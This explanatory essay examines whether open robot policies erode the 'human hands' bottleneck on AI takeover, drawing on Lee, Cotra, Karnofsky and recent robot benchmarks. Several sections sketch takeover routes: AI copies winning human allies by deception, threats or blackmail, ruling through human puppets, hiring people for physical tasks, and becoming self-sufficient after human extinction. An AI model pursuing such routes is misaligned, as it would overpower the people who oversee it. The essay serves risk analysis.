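# Do open robot policies weaken the argument that AI would need human hands to take over?

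## What are the physical-actuation bottleneck and an open robot policy?

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about whether AI systems could one day take over the world, meaning gain lasting control of it against the will of the people who live there, whether or not those people survive. One reason for doubt has to do with hands. AI systems run on machines that people build, power and repair, and robots cannot yet do most of that work. The physical-actuation bottleneck is the claim that this need for human hands limits an AI's power over the physical world, however clever the AI becomes. (Roboticists use "actuation" for making parts move.)

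Recent work in robotics gives some reason to question the claim. A robot policy is the model that turns a robot's camera images, sensor readings and instructions into movements. Since 2024, several developers have released open robot policies, which means they have published the models' weights (the learned numbers that make them work) so that anyone can download, run and adapt them. An AI can download them too, so its dependence on human hands might be shrinking.

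### The argument from human hands

In 2014, before today's robots went on sale, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in Vox that machines depend on people for energy, raw materials and repair, and probably always will. He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI. According to Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014), which summarised the article, Lee saw an infinite regress: robots able to build and fix every machine in the world would be so complex that they would need still more robots to service them. Robots of one kind might end the regress by repairing one another, as doctors treat other doctors, but Lee thought this unlikely. His claim that machines depend on people has lasted. A more recent research note on AI safety, *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, describes current AI systems, however capable, as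 "bottlenecked by their need for human hands".

In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. An AI acts on the physical world only through things that move, such as motors, valves, vehicles and people.
2. For most of the varied work that keeps an economy running, the capable movers today are human hands.
3. An AI that loses human cooperation therefore loses its power supply, its chips and its repairs.
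4. So an AI takeover must wait for robots that can do this work.

Few people would dispute the first premise, as long as "things that move" includes people. A persuasive email changes nothing at a power station until somebody acts on it. Open robot policies threaten the second premise, which describes robots as they are now and so could stop being true.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, explained the third premise in more detail in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. Just to keep running, AI systems without people would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power plants, buildings and chips they depend on. To grow, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power sources. Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems that could keep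 all this going if every human died.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the three premises, though. It also requires that an AI attempting a takeover would lose human cooperation. An AI might keep some people working for it by deceiving, paying or threatening them. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* credits Cotra with the view that self-sufficiency is a prerequisite for any durable takeover, but her position is weaker. She thinks AI systems would need to be self-sufficient before they could kill everyone, since otherwise they would be "taking themselves down with us", but she finds it plausible that they could firmly control the world while people still did key physical tasks for them.

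Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, makes a similar distinction in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team asked what an AI would need to cause human extinction. One of the four requirements they identified was the ability to keep operating without human support, because the AI would still have work to do after society began to collapse. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, an analysis of automated industrial growth, says many routes to takeover pass through AI control of new physical infrastructure, so others may not. The argument that AI would need human hands is therefore strongest when applied to extinction.

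### Moravec's paradox

The second premise rests on Moravec's paradox, an old observation about which skills are hard to give computers. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but software took until the 2010s to match people at marking out the cats in a photograph. Moravec's explanation was that natural selection had worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and on abstract thought for perhaps a hundred thousand, so the older skills are highly refined and feel effortless. Erdil adds that selection would have done little to improve a skill unless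 it also mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. On this reasoning, car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons should keep their jobs longer than programmers, and the people who maintain power stations and chip factories do work much like the mechanics'.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and computers, or hard for both, and the tasks that remain are bound to show the pattern. He also recalls that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning brought a sudden jump in object recognition around 2012, after which people stopped mentioning it. Narayanan calls the belief that robotics must improve slowly a "false comfort". That seems right as a point about forecasting, since the paradox can't show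 how long robots will lag behind people. But the bottleneck argument doesn't need the paradox, because its second premise requires only that robots lag behind people now.

### The claim that skill can be downloaded

The case against the bottleneck is that factories already make robot arms, wheeled robots and humanoids, and that these have mostly lacked control software good enough to make use of them. Developers now post such software on public websites, so on this view an AI that needed hands would have to find a robot and load the file.

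*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. It describes robots as the arms and legs of a body whose brain could eventually be AI, and warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". Its concern is that adversaries will hijack other people's robots, which doesn't involve published weights. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra leans the same way, saying that poor cognitive abilities probably hold humanoid robots back more than poor bodies do. Lee replies that the robots also fall well short of people in their hands, durability and repair costs. If Cotra is right, a good enough downloadable policy would remove the larger obstacle, but if Lee is right, several others would remain.

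### How a robot policy works

A robot has several parts that a policy does not replace. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) lists actuators such as motors and grippers, sensors, control systems, structural materials, a power source and computers fast enough to respond in time. The policy belongs to the control system. Engineers once wrote that part by hand, with equations for each movement. Now they usually train a neural network to do the job, and a typical network for handling objects works in a cycle:

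1. The robot's cameras take pictures and its sensors measure the position of each joint. A person, or another program, supplies an instruction in ordinary words, such as "put the mug on the tray".
2. Software converts the pictures, measurements and words into lists of numbers that the network can process.
3. The network computes a short sequence of movements, often covering a second or less. For a single arm, seven numbers can describe each movement: three to shift the gripper, three to turn it, and one to open or close it.
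4. The robot's motor controllers carry out some or all of the sequence.
5. The cameras take new pictures and the cycle begins again, until the robot finishes the task or somebody stops it.

The repetition lets the robot correct itself. If the mug slips, the next pictures show its new position, and the network computes a different reach. Repetition can also compound errors, because a small one may leave the robot in a position unlike anything in its training data, where its next movement is more likely to be wrong.

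A robot policy's output mostly specifies positions. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, acknowledged in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that current models basically learn to move between defined poses. They mostly do not learn how hard to press. Humanoids may also need another policy for balance, which developers train by trial and error in simulation.

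### Vision-language-action models and world action models

Training a policy takes recordings of robots at work, which are scarce. Stanford University's review compares the roughly 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, used to train one large language model with the about one million episodes in one of the largest robot collections. An episode is a record of one task from start to finish. Developers work around the shortage by starting from a model already trained on other data. The two main kinds of open policy differ in what that other data is.

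A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a model that has learned from images and text. Google DeepMind introduced the type in 2023. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes VLAs as treating control as next-token prediction. Such a VLA predicts the next piece of a movement much as a language model predicts the next piece of a sentence, with a separate token for each small step in the gripper's position. Other VLAs generate a whole stretch of smooth movement at once. Either way, the policy inherits a good deal of knowledge about what things are and what people mean. In Parada's example in Quanta Magazine, a person tells a robot "I'm thirsty," and the model can infer that the person wants a drink and generate the steps for fetching one, which programmers previously had to write out.

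A world action model starts from video. It predicts the coming video frames and the robot's actions together, so it has to represent both how the scene will look as the mug rises and which movements would raise it. It inherits something closer to a sense of how objects behave when pushed, lifted or dropped. Runway, a video-generation company, reports in *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) that ordinary web video worked as well for pretraining its policy as video of teleoperated robots, which a person steers from a distance. This could help with the data shortage, because web video is plentiful and teleoperation is slow and costly. A model that has learned from video still benefits from some further training on the particular robot it will control.

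### What an open release permits

With a closed policy, the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use them. Publishing the weights gives up most of that control. Praxis-1, Runway's world action model, can run on a data-center chip, a workstation, or a small computer inside the robot. Users therefore don't have to send anything to Runway, and Runway has no way to stop the robot.

The user can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples for a new task or machine. Runway supplies the code for this, including code for LoRA, a method that needs less computation because it trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. Runway's partners have adapted the model to a legged humanoid, an industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot. The license allows commercial use. Anyone who has the model file can copy it without limit, and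 once copies are in circulation, no developer can recall them all.

The history of such releases is short. Four of them mark its course:

- **2024:** OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model from a group of university and industry researchers.
- **February 2025:** π0, a vision-language-action model from the American start-up Physical Intelligence.
- **August 2026:** Xiaomi-Robotics-1, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. According to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), Xiaomi first trained it on more than 100,000 hours of UMI data, which people record with hand-held grippers, and then on more than 10,000 hours of data from different kinds of robots. The release came about a month after the model's introduction and included code for adapting it to real robots.
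- **November 2026:** Praxis-1, which Runway had introduced in September and released with a promise already made that the weights would be open.

### Five conditions for doing without human hands

A downloaded policy moves nothing until it runs on a robot, and one working robot does not keep a power grid going. To do without human hands, an AI would need all of the following:

1. **Control skill:** it needs software that can carry out the necessary physical tasks, including tasks and places that were not in the training data.
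2. **Capable bodies:** it needs robots whose hands, senses and strength are good enough for the work.
3. **Reliability:** the robots have to keep working for long periods without a person to help, reset or repair them.
4. **Sufficient numbers:** there have to be enough robots, in the right places, to replace the people who do the work now.
5. **Access:** the AI has to be able to command the robots, which today belong to people who can switch them off.

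A surplus of one condition can partly make up for a shortage of another. In the debate with Cotra, Lee thought that if the world were full of cheap, reliable humanoids with bad hands, they could still do most jobs if people redesigned the machines around them with bigger knobs. An open robot policy directly supplies only the first condition, control skill.

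## Which steps of an AI takeover need hands, and could people supply them?

How much an AI would need robots depends on its goal. A takeover can involve up to three steps. The AI would have to overcome the people who opposed it, then keep control while people still did the physical work. If it meant to kill everyone, it would also have to survive without people. All three steps need hands of some kind. People might supply them for the first two, but nobody would be alive to do so for the third.

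### Overcoming human opposition

Lee returned to the subject in a 2023 essay in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He wrote that intelligence would help an AI trying to take over the world, but "you can’t control the world without manpower ...", and a rogue AI would start with none of these. Few if any robots, he added, were agile enough for jobs such as mending overhead power lines and buried fiber-optic cables, driving delivery trucks, and replacing failed servers. Replying to readers, he concluded that people should avoid putting AI in charge of weapons and key infrastructure, and worry less about preventing anyone from creating a hostile AI.

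Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had already argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that a lack of bodies would not save people. By "defeat" he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He leaves superintelligence out of it and assumes only an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. His case then runs roughly as follows:

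1. Training such a system costs far more than running it. Whoever trains the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year, which is equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.
2. The copies earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, so their numbers and resources grow.
3. They acquire places where nobody can switch them off. Human allies, won over by deception, threats or promises, rent the property and the servers on their behalf.
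4. From these "AI headquarters" they build or seize enough military power to beat everyone else.

When people ask how software without a body could be dangerous, Karnofsky compares it to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilization on Earth but can act only through the internet. He thinks we should be worried about such people.

The comparison works well for making money, doing research and breaking into computer systems, which can all be done through the internet, but less well for the fourth step, in which somebody on Earth has to assemble the weapons. Lee had read Karnofsky's post and could not accept this step, because he expected workers and officials to notice a private army before it was big enough to matter. Karnofsky also takes as a premise that AI systems everywhere would work together against people. He asks whether they could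 win and leaves for later whether they would try.

Karnofsky and Lee disagree less about robots than this suggests. Karnofsky expects people to give AI systems direct control of many robots and weapons because they will benefit from doing so. Lee accepts that if people put AI in charge of everything, they will be in trouble if it turns against them. Neither thinks an AI must have its own robots at the outset. They disagree about whether enough people would do physical work for an AI, or give it control of their machines, before anyone stopped it.

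### Holding control while people do the work

Human rulers have always relied on other people to farm, build and fight for them. An AI could likewise conceivably be in firm control of a world whose power stations people still maintain, and Cotra, as the previous section noted, finds this plausible. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes one version, in which an AI secretly gains control of a single country, as the hidden adviser of a dictator or behind an elected figurehead. It governs through "human puppets" while it builds up robotic infrastructure, and people do the work until the robots are ready. The country is most vulnerable to outside attack during this period, so the AI has reason to hurry.

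People would do much of the labor without being ordered to. They run power stations because they want electricity for themselves, and would presumably continue under a government they disliked. An AI that drew on the same grid would have to keep people from cutting off its power, which is much easier than running the grid. One reader of Lee's essay in Understanding AI pointed out that Amazon warehouse workers already follow a computer's instructions on what to fetch and pack, and that drivers follow directions from Google Maps. An AI that got into such systems would have human hands straight away. Lee answered that he had trouble seeing how anyone gets from traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones to taking over the world. His doubt seems fair, because people follow these instructions when they are ordinary and might well stop if told to do something strange.

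In this step, the physical-actuation bottleneck is the workers' ability to refuse to work. As long as an AI depends on them, a large enough refusal would shut it down. If robots could do the same work, a refusal would not harm the AI.

### Surviving with no people

An AI that had killed everyone would have no people left to do physical work, so it would need robots or something else that could do their job. Self-sufficient AI, in Cotra's sense, meets this requirement and can keep making copies of itself indefinitely without people.

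Whether AI meets the definition depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be able to run a power plant through robots, but if people had kept that job and then all died, the AI could lose power before it built the robots it needed. Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and thinks anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future.

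The requirement might be easier to meet than it sounds, partly because the machines need not look like today's robots. In their *Asterisk* debate, Cotra and Lee discussed whether very intelligent AI systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Cotra is reluctant to call this very unlikely. Lee thinks a smart enough AI would probably find some way to replace human bodies, though it might need a different kind of technology that took decades to develop.

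A small stock of robots might also be enough to begin with. If everyone died, the world's solar panels, spare parts and idle chips would remain, and a few capable robots might use this salvage to keep running while they built more. But those few robots would have to do, or learn to do, every job in a supply chain that now runs through thousands of specialized firms before the salvage ran out. Much better robot skill would do far more to make this believable than a larger number of mediocre robots would.

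Self-sufficiency probably won't arrive on a particular day. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones on the way to full automation. Each concerns what would happen to a sector of the economy if all the people in it stopped work:

- **Adequacy:** output would fall by less than 100%. The machines could produce something by themselves, however slowly and badly.
- **Parity:** losing all the people would slow the sector down less than losing all the AI systems would.
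- **Supremacy:** output would go up, because people had become a hindrance.

Farming has not reached adequacy despite its machinery, because without people the tractors and combine harvesters would stand still and everyone would starve. Chess is past supremacy, because a person helping the computer adds cost without improving its play.

Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, meaning the whole chain of chip factories, their equipment suppliers, power plants and so on. She thought AI research was very close to adequacy and would not have been totally shocked if it had already got there. Parity in research might follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She expects that by then AI systems could learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from far less data than they need now. Adequacy in production would then mostly require installing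 AI in enough places and manufacturing enough machines for it to control.

Adequacy in production is a slightly weaker condition than self-sufficiency. If the machines made one new chip for every ten that wore out, production would count as adequate, but the AI population would be shrinking. Supremacy in production is well beyond self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks that by that stage every country would rely on a wholly automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over. Supremacy would therefore be enough for a takeover, but this doesn't show that a takeover requires it.

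### Forecasts of self-sufficiency

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. In the debate, Lee put the chance of one within twenty years at less than 10%, gave fifty years as his median, and thought there was a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

Lee's main evidence is how slowly robots have spread even when they work. Six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's sidewalk delivery robots at George Mason University, where they brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee can't say exactly why. He suspects a mixture of repair costs, engineering work and thin profits. His other example is driverless taxis, which now basically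 work but will still take years to spread. Based on this record, he expects it to take ten to twenty years to go from the first robot with all the relevant abilities of a human body to 100 million or more of them.

Cotra bases her forecast on the expectation that companies will automate physical and software work in parallel and that AI will become much more intelligent in general. She also suspects that robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies, in which case smarter AI would make the existing bodies useful. She doubts that delays of the kind Lee describes, whether from regulation, culture or physical obstacles, would hold up adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was capable enough. The industry does not have to win over customers, as a lunch restaurant would, and it is already trying to automate itself.

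Lee's examples are better evidence about the present than about the world Cotra imagines. Starship's engineers worked at human speed, and a great many AI engineers might have solved the same problems sooner. Still, more intelligence would not obviously fix thin margins or worn-out motors. If the early steps of Cotra's sequence come on time and robots continue to spread at Starship's pace, Lee will have been right about the part that matters for whether AI would need human hands.

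### Know-how that nobody wrote down

To replace a technician, a robot would need the technician's knowledge as well as the ability to move like one. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee asked how long the rest of humanity would need to restart the semiconductor factories if every employee in the industry disappeared but all the machines and textbooks remained. He thought it would quite possibly take decades. Thousands of people in Taiwan know particular things about particular machines, such as which settings prevent a certain fault, and much of this knowledge isn't in any textbook. He believes the rest of the economy is full of similar cases.

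Cotra gave two replies. The first is that AI systems will already have learned this know-how, because automating the Taiwanese worker's job is profitable and companies will train AI to do it. The second is that AI systems may become so good at learning that they don't need this training. Given an unfamiliar machine, they would read the textbooks, do the job badly for a while, and improve by trial and error.

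Ordinary trades offer some evidence for the first reply. The data company HUMXN (2026) announced in October that it would pay for plumbing, electrical and heating repairs in homes in Minneapolis, Chicago and Miami to turn the work into training data for robots. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*, wearable sensors record video of the repairs. So at least one company thinks data on how plumbers work is worth the price of the repairs. But every city has thousands of leaking pipes, and a company can record as many repairs as it can pay for. There are far fewer examples of how to set one machine in one chip factory, and the factory's owner would have to agree to the recording.

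Lee doubted the profit motive too. A factory that replaced its staff would save their wages, but he was unsure that it would make chips much faster. Clara Collier, the moderator, pointed out that a shortage of trained people already makes it hard to expand chipmaking in the United States. Cotra added that the gain would come mainly from producing more chips overall. She said AI companies already strain TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, and that TSMC is raising production too slowly for the demand she expects. Collier also raised a problem that may be harder to solve, which is that chipmaking depends on thousands of components and materials from further up the supply chain, and there is much less reason to train a specialist AI for many of them. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover these, just as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at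 around the same time.

That answer depends on the second reply, but trial and error takes time, and chips and power plants wear out in the meantime. If restarting a chip factory took AI systems two years, they could probably wait. If it took the decades that Lee imagines for people, they might not have enough working chips left to finish. The first reply is also limited by time, since AI systems can only learn from the experts while the experts are alive and willing to be recorded. An AI that planned ahead would have good reason to keep them at work until it had learned what it needed.

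### People as an AI's hands

An AI could try to use people instead of robots by paying, persuading or threatening them, and it could also do their thinking for them. Payment is the easiest of these to study because some AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) have been paying people since the beginning of 2026.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February, lets AI agents advertise tasks, choose workers and pay them. It now lists more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire, and one of its slogans is "Give your AI a body." *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an AI that hires people gains every physical ability they have, including driving cars and moving objects.

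The actual business has been more modest. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected all 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 had come through channels meant for software, although a person may have been behind some of them. The median pay was $25. Workers had sent in about 51,000 applications, but only 37 tasks were marked "completed", and 35 of those listed no hired worker. A reporter who tried the site for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing.

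More tasks were on offer by the end of May. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779, nearly half of which involved doing something in the physical world. Posters had already cancelled more than half of the 779. Only 72 had labels naming an agent or bot as the employer, and these came from 20 account names. The labels are poor evidence of whether a human or software posted a task, because in February the site had labeled all 99 software-posted tasks as coming from humans.

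Together, the counts suggest that many people are willing to do physical tasks for AI agents, but that agents have so far found little for them to do. The typical job is an errand, such as photographing a shop for $25, and hiring strangers for errands would not keep a power grid running. RentAHuman's founders report in Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* that AI and robotics companies have also used the site to collect data, including recordings of household chores for training robots. An AI with money could in principle do the same, paying people for data to train the robots that would replace them.

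AI agents have also hired people for steadier jobs, on a very small scale. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents run businesses, rented a shop in San Francisco in 2026 and gave it to an agent called Luna, which uses Anthropic's Claude models, to run. Luna chose the stock, the prices and the decor. It also advertised for staff and interviewed them by telephone. Andon Labs told blooloop that this was "because Luna knew that she needed them". Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found human attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves. An AI agent also hired the barista at the company's café, reading the résumés and making the offer.

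The arrangement still depends on people wherever law or money is involved. Luna's two full-time workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). In August Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and someone had to remind it. People then reviewed the decision and carried it out. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that the agent had difficulty acting unless someone prompted it. Better models may well fix the forgetfulness, but a person will still have to sign the lease. An AI acting against people's wishes would need human accomplices, or very good forgeries, to get the same legal and financial standing.

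Money also becomes much less useful to an AI once a conflict is in the open. Governments can freeze accounts, and employees who didn't know what their work was for may quit. The AI would then have to rely on people who supported it or feared it.

The evidence on persuasion is thinner. In the discussion of Lee's essay in Understanding AI, one reader remarked that whole industries already get large numbers of people to believe false things and act on them. Another replied that such movements consist mostly of true believers, who are drawn in large part by each other's company, so software might struggle to start one from nothing. But the same reader granted that a forum bot could easily have started QAnon, the American conspiracy movement. An AI would need to convince only enough people in the right jobs, but believers in a cause don't usually have the skills for those jobs, such as experience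 with high-voltage transformers.

Threats might work on people whom money and arguments could not move. Cold Takes mentions political leaders and the heads of companies that run many AI systems. An AI could blackmail a dozen people by itself, but it would need enforcers to make millions of people work. If those enforcers were human, the AI would have to pay, persuade or threaten them too. Robots might therefore be useful to an AI as guards some time before they were skilled enough to work as mechanics.

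An AI could also do people's thinking for them. In the debate with Lee, Cotra described workers wearing head cameras, and earpieces through which an AI would tell them what to do. They would need no expertise, because the AI would have it. Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run an entire society like this a decade or more before robots could do everything people can do at a reasonable cost. But he thought, or at least hoped, that people wouldn't put up with it.

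Earpieces would still weaken the workers' position. A chip factory cannot easily replace a striking engineer who has twenty years of experience, but if any healthy adult could do the job by following an AI's instructions through an earpiece, a strike by engineers would achieve little. As with the robots, though, the AI would first need to acquire the know-how that nobody wrote down, because it can only dictate what it knows.

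### How many people an AI would need

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee did not dispute this. Both discussed how many people the chips, power and mines depend on, but nobody has done the detailed mapping Cotra would like to see, which would show how many people could die without affecting the AI systems at all.

To kill everyone and keep operating, an AI must need no human workers. To take control, it can need only as many people as it can count on to work for it, by whatever means. An AI that needs tens of millions of people needs something like the cooperation of a large country, which it can't easily keep secret or obtain by force. If it needs only a few thousand or a few hundred, a small group of willing defectors or frightened captives might be enough. This is why Cotra thinks it matters so much for judging the danger whether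 the figure is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. A fall from tens of millions to thousands could decide whether people are still able to stop a takeover by refusing to work.

The number of people needed also depends on how long the AI has to last and how many copies of it run. The guess of tens of millions is for sustaining the present AI population, with its constant supply of new chips. An AI that ran fewer copies on the chips it already had would still need people to maintain power and cooling, but it could do without mines and chip factories for some years. It would therefore probably need far fewer people to get through a crisis than to keep running indefinitely.

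Suppose the true figure is 30 million people. If robots took over 99% of their work, the rest would occupy 300,000 people, and at 99.9% it would occupy 30,000. Lee objects that the number of people would fall more slowly than the amount of work, because the leftover tasks are scattered across the world. If an AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the one thing in a hundred that the robots can't, even if it comes up once a week. The same goes for logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect cables. When Cotra asked whether millions of robots might need only thousands of people alongside them, Lee said no, though he didn't know whether the answer was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

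The objection holds as long as robots fail at the odd tasks left once the routine work is automated. Those tasks differ from one mine or crawl space to another, and developers can't collect training examples in every one, so a robot would have to handle unfamiliar places and problems to replace the last person on the site.

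## What can open robot policies do in settings they were not trained for?

Roboticists call it "transfer" when a policy succeeds with objects, places, tasks or robots that were not in its training data. Transfer matters more here than skill at practiced tasks, because robots would have to do the odd jobs that would otherwise keep people on site. A policy that works only where it was trained, such as one that can fold towels on only one table, would be little use in a power station.

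*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tests two degrees of transfer in simulation. In twelve of its tasks, the robot has training examples of the task, but the lighting, background and objects change, and up to 25 pieces of clutter lie on the table. In eight others, the training data contains no demonstrations of the task but does include the skills it requires, such as grasping. An AI looking after machinery would need both kinds of transfer, and sometimes a harder kind in which the skill itself is new.

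### Picking and placing in simulation

When Runway released Praxis-1, it quoted a score from RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks from the chip company NVIDIA. In each task, a simulated robot arm at a table receives an instruction, for example to put an apple and an orange on a plate and then a banana in a bowl. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) describes all 120 as pick-and-place tasks, though some also involve counting, stacking or turning an object the right way up.

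Yang and colleagues designed their test to measure how well policies transfer to new settings. Many older simulated tests trained and tested policies in nearly identical scenes, so a policy could score well by memorizing them. The five policies that Yang and colleagues tested had learned robot control from recordings of real robots and had never practiced in the simulator.

Detecting success is easy in a simulation because the software tracks every object's position. The robot succeeds if the fruit ends up in the right places, even if it picked up the wrong thing on the way. The software logs wrong grasps, drops and collisions separately, and gives partial credit for steps such as grasping an object and holding it over the target. π0.5, an open model from Physical Intelligence, completed 13.5% of the complex tasks but earned 44% of the available credit on them, so it often completed part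 of a task before failing.

On NVIDIA's leaderboard of 5 December 2026, the main entries stood as follows:

| Policy | Success on all tasks | Success on complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | 57.1% | 50.6% |
| Lakeside | 51.0% | 42.4% |
| BiMind v0.5 | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| Praxis-1 | 46.2% | 40.0% |
| FLUX 3 Action | 42.9% | 28.2% |
| Cosmos3 Nano | 36.8% | 25.3% |
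| π0.5 | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| π0-FAST | 15.5% | 2.9% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| π0 | 5.0% | 0.0% |

Open policies have improved quickly. π0 completes one task in twenty, while Praxis-1, which came out 21 months later, completes nearly half. The gain over π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that predicts its movements as tokens, is smaller but still threefold.

The two highest entries, AMP1 and SenseNova-RoboRSI, work differently. NVIDIA classes them as agentic language models. Anthropic has also found that the strongest general-purpose models can help a vision-language-action model with tasks it can't do alone. AMP1, the best system, fails about one attempt in seven, so it is getting close to solving this kind of task, at least in simulation.

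Small differences in the table are weak evidence that one policy is better than another. Luck might account for much of the gap between Praxis-1, which succeeded in 555 of 1,200 attempts, and FLUX 3 Action, which succeeded in 515. NVIDIA notes that a success rate of about 90% has a margin of error of two percentage points even after 1,030 attempts, and that most published tests run too few attempts to distinguish two policies. NVIDIA has also paused new submissions while it revises how it accepts them.

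Yang and colleagues also looked for what makes policies fail. When they replaced the normal instructions with vaguer ones, π0.5's success rate fell from 28.0% to 15.3%. On two simple tasks, π0.5 succeeded at least 90% of the time under every change of lighting, but only 60% of the time when they moved the camera on the robot's wrist. A person can straighten a knocked camera in a few seconds, but robots working alone would have to notice the problem and fix it themselves.

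### Tests on real robots

A simulated test is useful only if it predicts what happens on real robots. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared seven publicly available policies on real robots, using evaluators at seven universities who all had the same model of robot arm. An evaluator arranged a scene, made up an instruction, and ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which. The evaluator then scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and said which had done better. The evaluators made 612 of these comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 attempts.

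RoboLab-120 and RoboArena rank policies in the same order, but Yang and colleagues could compare only four policies that had been tested on both. The four are closely related, and none is among the systems now at the top of the RoboLab leaderboard. The match is encouraging, but it doesn't show that AMP1 would succeed 86% of the time at a real table.

*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, from the robotics newsletter itcanthink, reports that teams that volunteered to evaluate policies for RoboArena often left some of their assigned comparisons unfinished. It also says that both leaderboards consist largely of picking and placing, and that no policy wins on every leaderboard. π0.5 has stayed competitive for longer than language models usually do, probably because Physical Intelligence trained it on tens of thousands of hours of good robot data.

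A much larger test took place in September and October 2026. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, took robots to 124 sites, among them offices, homes, food courts and factories. They tested five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose AI models on four types of robot, in two ways:

- **Without training for the task:** evaluators compared two systems at a time on the same robot with the same objects and instruction, again without knowing which was which. They made 5,699 comparisons. All the systems struggled to complete tasks reliably.
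- **With training for the task:** each vision-language-action model received 100 demonstrations of each task before its test. There were 20 tasks, five for each type of robot, and they included stacking cups, opening a microwave, pouring a liquid and sweeping with a dustpan and brush.

The demonstrations in the second test came from the same site and the same robot, so the policies didn't have to generalize far. Even so, none of them completed any of the five tasks on the humanoid, a Unitree G1, and their average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. They did better on the robot arms, but no policy led on all of them. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 came first on a cheap single arm, and π0.5 came first on a research-grade arm and a two-armed robot. A policy's ranking without training also did not reliably predict its ranking afterwards. Someone choosing an open policy for a new job would therefore have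 to try several on the actual robot.

*LM-X* (2026) reports a smaller test of seven tasks on four types of robot, with 20 attempts at each task. After the same training on each task, GR00T N1.7 succeeded 50.7% of the time on average and π0.5 36.4%. LM-X, the model the paper introduces, reached 73.5%. Developers have an incentive to choose tests that suit their own model, and 20 attempts leave a lot of room for chance. The more interesting result is that LM-X succeeded 80% of the time on two tasks with a robot that was absent from its earlier training.

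Runway reports a similar result for Praxis-1, which scored 80.0% in a simulated test on a Google robot that was not in its training data before fine-tuning, compared with 52.4% for the robot's original policy. Open policies seem fairly good at adapting to a new robot arm when someone supplies examples. They are much worse at doing a new task without examples, which is the ability an AI without people would need most.

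### Long household tasks

Most of these tests last a minute or two and involve a few objects on a table. Real jobs have more steps, and errors accumulate. A robot that gets each step right nine times in ten will finish a ten-step job about one time in three.

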